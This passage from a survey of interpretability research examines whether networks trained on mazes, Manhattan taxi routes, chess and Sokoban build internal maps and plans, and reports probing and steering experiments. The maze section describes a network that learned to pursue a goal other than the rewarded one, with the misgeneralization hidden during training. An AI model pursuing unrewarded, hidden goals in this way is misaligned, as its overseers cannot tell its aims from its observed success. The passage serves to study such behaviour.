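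The network trained on 100,000 mazes and received a reward whenever the mouse reached the cheese. The mouse always started in the bottom-left corner, and the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right.

Mini and colleagues then tested the network with cheese placed anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes passed it by and headed for the top-right corner, and occasionally reached neither. They analyzed about 5,200 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training block and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a square they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes.

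A statistical model based on three distances correctly predicted in 82.4 percent of cases whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was closer to the corner, fewer steps from the decision square, and closer to the decision square in a straight line.

Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby strengthens a network's pull toward it. The straight-line distance to the cheese should not matter to a network that uses only the number of steps through the maze. The evidence is thin, because leaving this distance out of their fitted model lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7 percent. They also fitted the model to 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, and the straight-line distance had no weight in three of them and the opposite effect in one.

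Both pulls would have been useful in training. Heading for the corner brought the mouse close to the cheese, and the pull of the cheese could then guide its last few steps. The two conflict only when the cheese is away from the corner.

### Redirecting the mouse

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and identified by eye 11 channels whose activations moved with it.

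Replacing these channels' activations with those from another maze changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's moves mainly, though not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

The researchers could also redirect the mouse by raising a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations at that layer. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the activation's position. This worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

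The effect was measured in mazes without cheese, as the average probability per step (a geometric mean) that the mouse would follow the direct path to the chosen square. On 13 × 13 mazes, this probability was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. At 0.695 per step, the mouse has less than a 3 percent chance of completing a ten-step path without a detour. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese outside those 11 channels.

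Mini and colleagues also edited all the activations at that layer. They recorded the activations with and without cheese in a maze and took the difference, which they call the cheese vector. Subtracting it at every step made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it made no difference, perhaps because the network could already detect the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner strengthened the mouse's tendency to go there, but subtracting it did not weaken that tendency.

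### What it means to represent a goal

In these experiments, a network represents a goal if its activations encode a location that its moves tend to lead toward. The 11 channels meet this standard, but they may encode only where the cheese is. If so, editing them would redirect the mouse for the same reason that moving the cheese does. The tendency to approach cheese would come from how later layers use the location, and the edits don't change those layers. To separate this tendency from the representation of location, a researcher could try to make the mouse avoid cheese while the network still represented the cheese's location correctly.

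The experiments do not show that the network plans a route, because it could follow the location signal one move at a time, using learned rules about walls and directions. Researchers have looked for plans more directly in networks trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

These results show that a network can learn to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The network was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, but it also learned to head for the corner. Watching it succeed in the training mazes would not have revealed this, because the cheese and the corner were in the same part of those mazes.

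### General language models on mazes

General language models can solve many small mazes, but they rely heavily on writing out a search. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested models on 100 images of mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 96 when it could reason in text first and 15 when it could not. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the format of the maze also matters. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86 percent of 5 × 5 mazes written as lists of connections, but 34 percent of those drawn as grids of characters.

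In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through text grids toward a goal. A nonlinear probe identified the contents of about 70 percent of cells. At its best grid size, it reached 76 percent, compared with 39 percent for a linear probe. On average, the nonlinear probe located the model's position and the goal to within two steps, but it often missed walls.

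This map is much coarser than the one in the best small transformers. This may be because a text grid lists its cells in order, so the model can look up a neighboring cell when it needs to, whereas a model given a shuffled list of connections must first piece them together.

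## Do networks trained on taxi routes learn the street map?

A transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan represents nearly every intersection and most of the streets between them, but some of its routes use streets that don't exist. Researchers first took those routes as evidence that the network had no coherent map. A later study of the same network's internal representations found a detailed map and traced most of the illegal turns to errors in how the network tracked its position on that map. Networks trained on shortest routes encode the map much less clearly.

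A network trained on taxi routes can store one map in its weights because every route comes from the same city. Unlike a maze network, it never receives a layout.

### Manhattan as a list of turns

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination, a list of moves, and a token that marks the end of the route. Each move is in one of eight compass directions, and an intersection has at most one street in each direction, so the origin and moves determine the route. The researchers made three sets of routes and trained a separate network on each.

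| Training set | How the routes were made | Sequences | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest route between the ends of a real taxi ride | 2.9 million | 120 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | The same, after lengthening streets at random to imitate traffic | 31 million | 1.7 billion |
| Random walks | Random legal turns from a random start | 91 million | 4.7 billion |

The network trained on shortest paths has 12 layers and 89 million weights. The other two have 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, far more than the board-game networks have.

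All three networks did well on the usual tests. Their top-ranked next turn was legal almost 100 percent of the time, and 96 to 99 percent of their routes for new pairs of origin and destination were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. A linear probe on the last layer identified the taxi's current intersection with 91 to 99 percent accuracy.

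### Testing a state by what can follow it

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show why a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

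Their alternative comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about sequences produced by systems with finitely many states. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. In the simplest description of such a system, each group of equivalent histories is one state. Researchers can therefore test whether a network tracks the state by comparing the continuations it allows after different histories, without examining its internals.

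Suppose a map has three junctions, A, B and C, in a row from west to east. A one-way street runs east from A to B, and a two-way street joins B and C.

| Junction | Legal next move | Legal two-move continuation |
|---|---|---|
| A | East | East, east |
| B | East | East, west |
| C | West | West, east |

A taxi going east from A and a taxi going west from C both arrive at B. A network with the right map should allow the same continuations after both routes. If it allows "east, west" after one and rejects it after the other, it does not represent the two taxis as being in the same place.

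A taxi can only go east from either A or B, so the next move doesn't distinguish the two junctions. The second move does, because "east, east" is legal only from A and "east, west" only from B. Vafa and colleagues call these shortest distinguishing continuations the Myhill–Nerode boundary. A network that confused A with B would predict the next turn correctly at both junctions but make an error on the turn after that.

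They turned this idea into three scores. Compression is the share of cases in which a network allows the same continuations after two histories that reach the same state. The other two scores compare histories that reach different states. Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the network reproduces, and distinction precision is the share of the network's own boundary that is correct.

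In the taxi data, the state includes the destination as well as the current intersection, because the route may end only at the destination. A network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every token in that continuation a probability above 1 percent. To measure compression, the researchers took pairs of histories, sampled 30 complete continuations after one history, and checked them all after the other. A pair failed if the network rejected even one token.

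| Training set | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks could distinguish different states but often failed to treat identical states alike. Its compression score was perfect when the test covered only the next token, but fell to 0.50 when the test covered complete continuations.

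The scores depend on how probable a token must be to count as allowed. At a threshold of one in 10,000, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction recall. At one in a million, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because many illegal turns now also counted as allowed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the networks coherent.

The test is also harder for the two networks trained on shorter routes than for the third. It uses histories that wander at random, unlike any of their training routes. These two networks have learned to give little probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, so even a network with a perfect map could score low on distinction recall after this training.

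The same applies to Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks from Li, Hopkins and colleagues. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, perhaps partly because it had learned which legal moves experts avoid.

### Detours and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues then forced the taxis to take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability. The destination always remained reachable. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

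| Training set | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

Unlike a driver who knows the streets, the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths usually could not recover from even a few wrong turns.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They sampled 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and fed them to an algorithm. The algorithm starts with the intersections in their true places and no streets. For each move, it adds the real street if there is one. Otherwise it adds a false street to whichever nearby intersection allows the largest number of the following moves.

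The map for the random-walk network contained streets that left an intersection in one direction and led in another, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. The algorithm failed to place 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

A network that had learned a good map but made occasional errors might produce the same mess. To check, Vafa and colleagues randomly changed moves in correct routes, about as often as the network made errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the network's was. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map of New York.

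This control rules out isolated errors as the explanation, but a network that loses track of its position would make connected ones. It might choose a turn that is legal at some other intersection and then continue as if it were there. These errors would be consistent with one another, so an algorithm that looks for the false street that best explains the following moves would reconstruct them as flyovers.

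### Inside the random-walk network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, published in September 2026, Pierre Beckmann, Matthieu Queloz and André Freitas averaged the random-walk network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average. This gave one direction in the residual stream for each intersection. At layer 18, these directions identified 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy on new rides.

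This agrees with the earlier probe, which had found the taxi's location. The dispute was about whether the network had learned the streets, and the researchers tested this in two ways.

The steering test replaced most of a short prompt's activations with averages, added the direction for one intersection, and gave the network a move. It then measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3 percent.

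The probing test used one linear probe for each of the eight moves. Each probe read the activations during an ordinary ride and predicted the direction of the intersection that its move would reach, whether or not the taxi made that move. The probes were right 89.2 percent of the time at intersections left out of their training.

A probe might compute part of this itself, for instance by learning that a move east shifts the taxi's coordinates by about one block. The steering test uses no trained probe, so its lower figure is the stronger evidence. It also shows that the network itself computes the effect of a move, which is one step of a forward model.

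### Moving the taxi and turning its compass

Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the taxi's position on this map. They chose two intersections, each one move from the destination but on different sides of it. The route took the taxi to the first intersection. In the layer 11 activations, they then subtracted the direction for the first intersection and added the direction for the second.

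In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that leads from the second intersection to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 percent of cases when the edit used random intersections. In a larger set of 24,877 cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 percent of the intersections tested.

The researchers found a separate representation of the direction to the destination, which they call a compass. It lies in a two-dimensional plane of the residual stream, where the angle gives the bearing from the taxi to its destination. On new rides, the angle was typically off by 18 degrees. When they set the angle by hand, the taxi headed in the chosen direction over the next 12 moves, again with a typical error of 18 degrees.

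They then removed the compass by deleting this plane from the activations at layer 18.

| Moves from start to destination | Reached with the compass | Reached without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 100% | 68% |
| 7–11 | 100% | 54% |
| 12–17 | 99% | 38% |
| 18–32 | 94% | 23% |

At every distance, at least 99.5 percent of the moves were still legal, so the network can follow the streets without computing where to go. A test that only checks whether turns are legal would not detect the loss of the compass. Deleting a random plane instead had almost no effect.

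### How the network loses its place

If the map is good, the bad routes need another explanation, and Beckmann and colleagues point to how the network stores intersections. The residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, but the directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 of them, so the directions have to overlap.

Researchers call this arrangement superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small networks, where it became more common as features became sparser (active less often). Intersections are extremely sparse features, since a taxi is at only one of thousands at a time.

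Superposition causes interference, because reading the activations along one direction also picks up part of whatever lies along overlapping directions. In the taxi network, the angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbor's averages 48 degrees, so a signal for one intersection also registers at about 67 percent strength for the other.

Suppose the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 360. The neighbor's signal is then about 240, and random activity in the same space has to favor the neighbor by 120 before the network mistakes one for the other. If the true signal drops to 171, the neighbor's drops with it, and a difference of 57 is enough. With thousands of rival intersections, some will gain that much by chance.

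The signal weakens on the routes Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map. Those routes linked intersections typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The network also imitates the random walks it was trained on, so its routes wander and can still be far from the destination late in a ride.

States in which the taxi had at least 60 moves behind it and 20 ahead made up 0.1 percent of ordinary rides and 5.4 percent of the test rides, but accounted for 57 percent of the rides that left the map. Distance to the destination seems to be one cause. Changing only the destination token, from a near intersection to a distant one, weakened the signal in 87 percent of cases. The researchers do not know what purpose this weakening serves.

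The network still reached its destination on 81 percent of these rides and made an illegal move on 8.5 percent. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by what the activations showed just before each one. They also measured how much of the probability of an illegal move disappeared when they removed everything except the true signal from the position space.

| State before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
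|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with an overlapping direction is strongest | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection is strongest, but others are also active | 24% | 90% |
| The signal is so weak that an unrelated intersection is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop is active, with high noise | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining cases were chance draws of moves with almost no probability.

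Overlap only partly explains the illegal moves in the detour test. In the largest group, which made up 49 percent of them, the intersection that replaced the true one had almost nothing in common with it, so the weak signal mattered more than the overlap. No single forced turn disrupted the position signal, but together the turns kept the taxi far from its destination on long, improbable routes.

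### Why similar intersections lie close together

Directions tend to overlap between intersections with the same legal moves, so confusing one intersection with another is often harmless. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their sets of legal moves and averaged the directions within each group. For 91 percent of intersections, the direction was closest to the average for its own group. Geographic neighbors also tend to have similar directions, but less so.

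In the three-junction example, A and B would lie close together because a taxi can only go east from either. If the network mistakes A for B, its next move is still legal, and it has one more turn to correct itself. When the taxi network made such a harmless mistake, the wrong intersection typically had the same legal moves as the true one. When an overlapping intersection caused an illegal move, the two intersections typically shared only a third of their legal moves.

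The network can correct itself because it also uses position information from earlier in the ride, so one wrong estimate among several right ones need not spoil the next. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, the researchers could read the current intersection in 99.8 percent of cases. When they erased the position information at all earlier moves, that share fell to 14.8 percent. When they erased all but the last six positions, it was 91.7 percent.

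The grouping may have begun as a step in learning. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 48 layers but only 384 numbers in each vector, on random walks and measured it as it learned.

| Training updates | Legal-move sets exactly right | Compass error | Intersections read with 90% accuracy | Streets read by probes | Test rides with no illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 39% | 33° | 4% | 12% | 3% |
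| 1,500 | 87% | 25° | 9% | 21% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 19° | 71% | 59% | 49% |
| 45,000 | 99% | 19° | 98% | 75% | 87% |
| 300,000 | 99% | 18° | 99.6% | 83% | 95% |

The network learned which moves are legal, and roughly where the goal lies, well before it could tell individual intersections apart. At 1,500 updates it had the right set of legal moves for most intersections but could reliably identify fewer than one in ten. One would expect this if it first sorted intersections into groups with the same legal moves, which improves its predictions, and then separated the members of each group. The grouping was tightest at 10,000 updates and loosened a little afterwards. These results come from a single training run.

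In a later study, Vafa's group treats grouping states by legal moves as a sign that a network has not learned the state itself. The taxi network groups states this way but also represents the states within each group separately. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found something similar in a network trained on random walks through small grids. Its middle layers arranged the cells by coordinates, and its last layers arranged them by available moves. In the last layers, all the central cells formed one cluster, and the edge cells were grouped by the directions open to them.

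### Strengthening the position signal

If the network fails because its position signal is too weak, strengthening the signal should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move and repeated all three original tests.

| Test | No edit | Signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detours completed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
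| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The edit cut the number of rides with illegal moves by about two-thirds, which strongly supports the account. It helped less with detours, where more than a quarter of the rides still failed. The researchers worked out the true position from the real map, so the edit also gave the network the information it had lost. The result shows that the network can use its map when it has the right position, but not whether it could have found that position by itself.

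They also argue that the compression score measures more than whether the network represents the current intersection correctly. In each of 146 pairs of histories that led to the same intersection, the activations encoded that intersection correctly after both histories. This included the 94 pairs that failed the test, where the errors arose later, during the continuations.

To confirm this, they kept 60 pairs of 12-move histories fixed and changed only the destination. With the destination up to 4 moves away, the score was 0.98. With the destination at least 61 moves away, it was 0.17, and illegal moves were about 150 times as frequent. The longest continuations had a median length of 85 moves, so a pair had to pass roughly 2,500 checks, and a network that rarely loses track of its position can still fail such a test most of the time.

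A high score can also mislead, because a network can give the same wrong continuations for two different histories. After only 200 training updates, the smaller network scored 0.40, although fewer than 2 percent of its test rides stayed on the map.

### What survives of the criticism

The random-walk network still doesn't meet the definition that Vafa and colleagues started from, which says that a network has recovered the world if the sequences it can generate are exactly the legal ones. This network generates some illegal ones, so a map of Manhattan drawn from its sampled routes would be bad, whatever its activations contain. The internal map isn't perfect either, since the two tests missed between a tenth and a quarter of the streets. The network has what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a *causal* world model, but it is not *causally complete*, much like the chess networks that a determined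 opponent can push into illegal moves.

Longer training helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller kind of network for six passes through the random walks instead of one. With random detours at 75 percent of turns, 85 percent of its routes were valid, compared with 74 percent for the original network. A version that also learned to predict its own next internal state reached 95 percent. Its reconstructed map still had some false streets, but they were fewer and mostly local.

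Beckmann and colleagues found that these two networks lost track of their position on 0.6 and 0.2 percent of moves, compared with 1.5 percent for the large network. Their internal maps were about as accurate as the large network's, so their better routes seem to come from more reliable use of the map.

The criticism holds up best for the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths. The table compares them with the large random-walk network.

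| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Position edit works more than half the time | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets read by probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Compass steering error | 26° | 23° | 18° |
| Rides with no illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Detours completed | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

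Both networks can track direction, so they can head toward a destination without a good map of the streets on the way. But the 12.7 percent figure understates how much the first network represents, because it comes from the averaged directions. In a separate comparison, a trained linear probe located the taxi 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the averaged directions. However, edits along the probe's directions moved the taxi less often than edits along the averaged ones, so much of the information the probe detects may have little effect on the network's choice of the next turn.

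The variety of the routes seems to explain the gap. A random walk can take any street from any intersection, but a shortest path between two points leaves out most of the alternatives. The amount of training doesn't explain it, because the random-walk network processed only 4.7 billion tokens in one pass, while the network trained on noisy shortest paths processed 8.4 billion in five passes over a smaller dataset.

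Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tried to fix the problem by changing the training objective while still training on shortest paths. With ordinary training, the compression score was 0.11, and the network completed 69 percent of routes when detours were introduced at 1 percent of turns. Their best method, which trained the network to predict eight tokens ahead and match its later internal states, raised these figures only to 0.14 and 73 percent.

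Baumgartner and colleagues found that training on random walks and training on shortest paths can also lead to different methods of navigation. Their grids had new labels every time, so each network had to work out the layout from a route through the grid. They erased the record of past directions at different layers and checked whether the network could still complete a loop. From layer 8 of 12 onward, the network trained on random walks no longer needed the record, because it had already combined the directions into a position. The network trained on shortest paths depended on the record in every layer. Further training with random walks as input made that network accurate on a wider range of routes, but didn't remove this dependence.

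## Do narrowly trained networks plan ahead?

Some narrowly trained networks plan ahead. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero's network represents moves two turns ahead and uses them to choose its next move. Networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban represent whole routes for the boxes they push. None of these networks learned by predicting moves in human games, and no published study appears to have tested for look-ahead in networks trained that way.

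### Present state, future moves and search

A network can represent the current board without representing future moves or positions. Othello-GPT uses local rules to find legal moves from the current position alone, and the cheese channels in the maze network represent a destination but not the steps to reach it. A claim that either network plans ahead would need evidence that it represents future moves.

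| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The network represents the present state | A probe reads the state, and editing it changes the output to match |
| It looks ahead | A probe reads a later move before the network makes it, and disrupting that representation changes the present choice |
| It searches | The activations contain several possible continuations, and the choice depends on how good each one's predicted outcome is |

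*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) says that a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

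Good moves alone are weak evidence of planning, because a network might recognize a strong move from the pattern of pieces. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator on three million chess puzzles to mark the best move on a picture of the board. On new puzzles that involve giving up a piece for a later gain, the generator found the right move 46 percent of the time. Copying the move from the most similar training position worked 16 percent of the time. We can't tell from the score whether the generator worked out the later gain internally or learned what such positions look like.

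### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and focuses on the promising ones. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network alone. This transformer, with 15 layers and 109 million weights, gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Even without search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

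Leela's training is narrow and uses positions from games that Leela networks played against themselves with the help of search. The policy network receives the board itself, with one token per square, and learns to predict how often the search visited each move. These targets already contain the results of looking ahead, so the training rewards look-ahead more directly than predicting human moves would.

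Players can judge many positions without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues picked positions where look-ahead should matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move, so that the third move is the solver's second. They kept the puzzles that Leela solved but a smaller version of it did not, about 22,500 in all. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

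The researchers then made a corrupted copy of each puzzle by changing a piece, choosing changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the smaller network's output. While Leela processed the original puzzle, they replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the corrupted copy. If Leela's choice depends on information stored at that square, the probability of the winning move should fall.

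In the early layers, the square where the two boards differed mattered most, and in the last layers it was the first move's destination (g6 in the example). In the middle layers, the third move's destination (h4) became unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. The largest effect among the 61 remaining squares averaged 0.55, enough to cut it to 37 percent.

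Information about h4, the third move's destination, can influence the first move only if it reaches g6, the first move's destination. An attention head in the twelfth layer, L12H12, often carries it there. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. In each puzzle, zeroing only the weight that links these two destinations tests how much the first move depends on that connection. Doing so lowered the log odds of the correct first move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

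Jenner and colleagues also found heads that follow the movements of particular pieces: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from reading its destination square, which should hide what the rook would attack from there. This lowered the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The result is hard to explain if the network represents only the current board, because the rook has not yet reached that square.

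The last test used a probe to find the third move's destination. The probe scores each square y using the activations at that square, h_y, and at the first move's destination, h_t:

score(y) = (U h_y)ᵀ(V h_t) + c

Training sets the probe's matrices U and V and its constant c. After the twelfth layer, the highest-scoring square was correct 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece starts from.

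The 92 percent figure applies to difficult puzzles that Leela solves and that have one best line, so it doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. The selection also favored sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original ones, and the effects were weaker when it landed elsewhere.

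### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting the move about to be played as the first. Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still higher than that of probes on a random network.

Disrupting the fifth move's destination affected the first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect depended on which moves shared a square. The effect was strong when the fourth move captured the piece the solver had moved on the third, and the fifth move went to a different square. Cruz found similar patterns for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that Leela uses some of the same mechanisms to look different numbers of moves ahead.

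Cruz also studied 609 positions where Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that a newer version of Leela also computed its candidate moves largely in parallel. In one position, it gave three moves probabilities between 26 and 36 percent, although one of them was immediate checkmate. Lin and colleagues traced this uncertainty to features that gave too much weight to defense.

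These experiments show that Leela represents more than one line of play, but they are weaker evidence that it searches. Its output probabilities add up to 100 percent, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the others more likely, even if the network never compares the lines' outcomes. Cruz also acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

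### When the network overrides its own solution

Leela can compute a winning line and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a preferred move from every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. For each layer, they removed the contributions of all later layers and applied the final output step. In some puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the full network chose another. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that Leela solved.

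The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination was again unusually important in the middle layers, and removing the single weight in L12H12 again had a large effect in over a tenth of cases. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in the solved puzzles.

The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, but Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers favor safer positions, with a better-protected king and fewer threats from the opponent. To test whether this preference explained Leela's choices, they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

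This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. But on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so the edit must do more than recover answers the network had already found. It may simply make attacking moves more likely, which would help because puzzle solutions are often sacrifices.

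The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes, because the search used in training favors the winning move when run on the forgotten puzzles, giving it 93 percent of visits on average. The researchers think the network carries over a preference that works well in ordinary games because such positions are so rare.

The result shows that knowing one of a network's mechanisms is not enough to predict its behavior. In every forgotten puzzle, Leela found the winning move but played a bad one. Someone who knew about its look-ahead could wrongly predict that it would play the winning move, and someone who saw only the bad move could wrongly conclude that it had missed the winning one. Interventions can show that a mechanism contributes to a decision, but predicting the decision also requires knowing what competes with that mechanism and which is stronger. The same problem arose with the chess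 networks that predicted illegal moves even though a probe could recover a board that ruled those moves out.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network in these studies, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), takes the board as input and learns by reinforcement, mainly from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels. Its training is model-free, meaning the designers gave it no component for predicting future states. Its three recurrent layers run three times before each action, and their activations keep the layout of the board.

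Bush and colleagues trained two linear probes on the network's activations at each square. One predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, and the other predicts the direction from which the player will next enter it. Each can also predict that this will never happen. The predictions form connected routes across the board. In the examples they examined, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. Making the network wait five steps before acting improved the routes.

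To test whether the network follows these routes, they built 200 levels for the player's route and another 200 for a box's route, each with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the network's activations at squares on the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the direction for entering it. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. The control used vectors from random probes instead.

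| Layer edited | Player's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing a box's planned direction changed its movement as intended in 49 percent of cases. The rate rose to 82 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. The network seemed to resist directions that would get the box stuck, and it usually returned to a better plan once the edits stopped.

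The network also sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though every step carried a penalty. Making it wait six steps at the start eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles, which suggests that the circling gives it more time to compute a plan.

These researchers found no sign that the network evaluated several plans and chose the best, though they had low confidence in this negative result. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found a mechanism closer to search. It identified channels in which a high activation at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction.

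The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time, which makes them part of a forward model. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When there are two possible routes for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active in one test level.

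The network therefore builds competing partial plans and selects among them, which meets much of the definition of search. Its evaluation is crude, because the activations don't measure route length. Shorter routes tend to win because they connect a box to its target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Whether the label fits depends on how much evaluation such reasoning requires.

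### Networks trained only on game records

Nobody appears to have run comparable tests on networks trained only on game transcripts. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites evidence of look-ahead in Leela, but for transcript-trained chess networks it cites only evidence that they represent the board and the players' skill. Yuan and Søgaard had Othello models produce two moves in a row, but a model could work out the second move after producing the first, so the test doesn't show whether the second move influenced the choice of the first.

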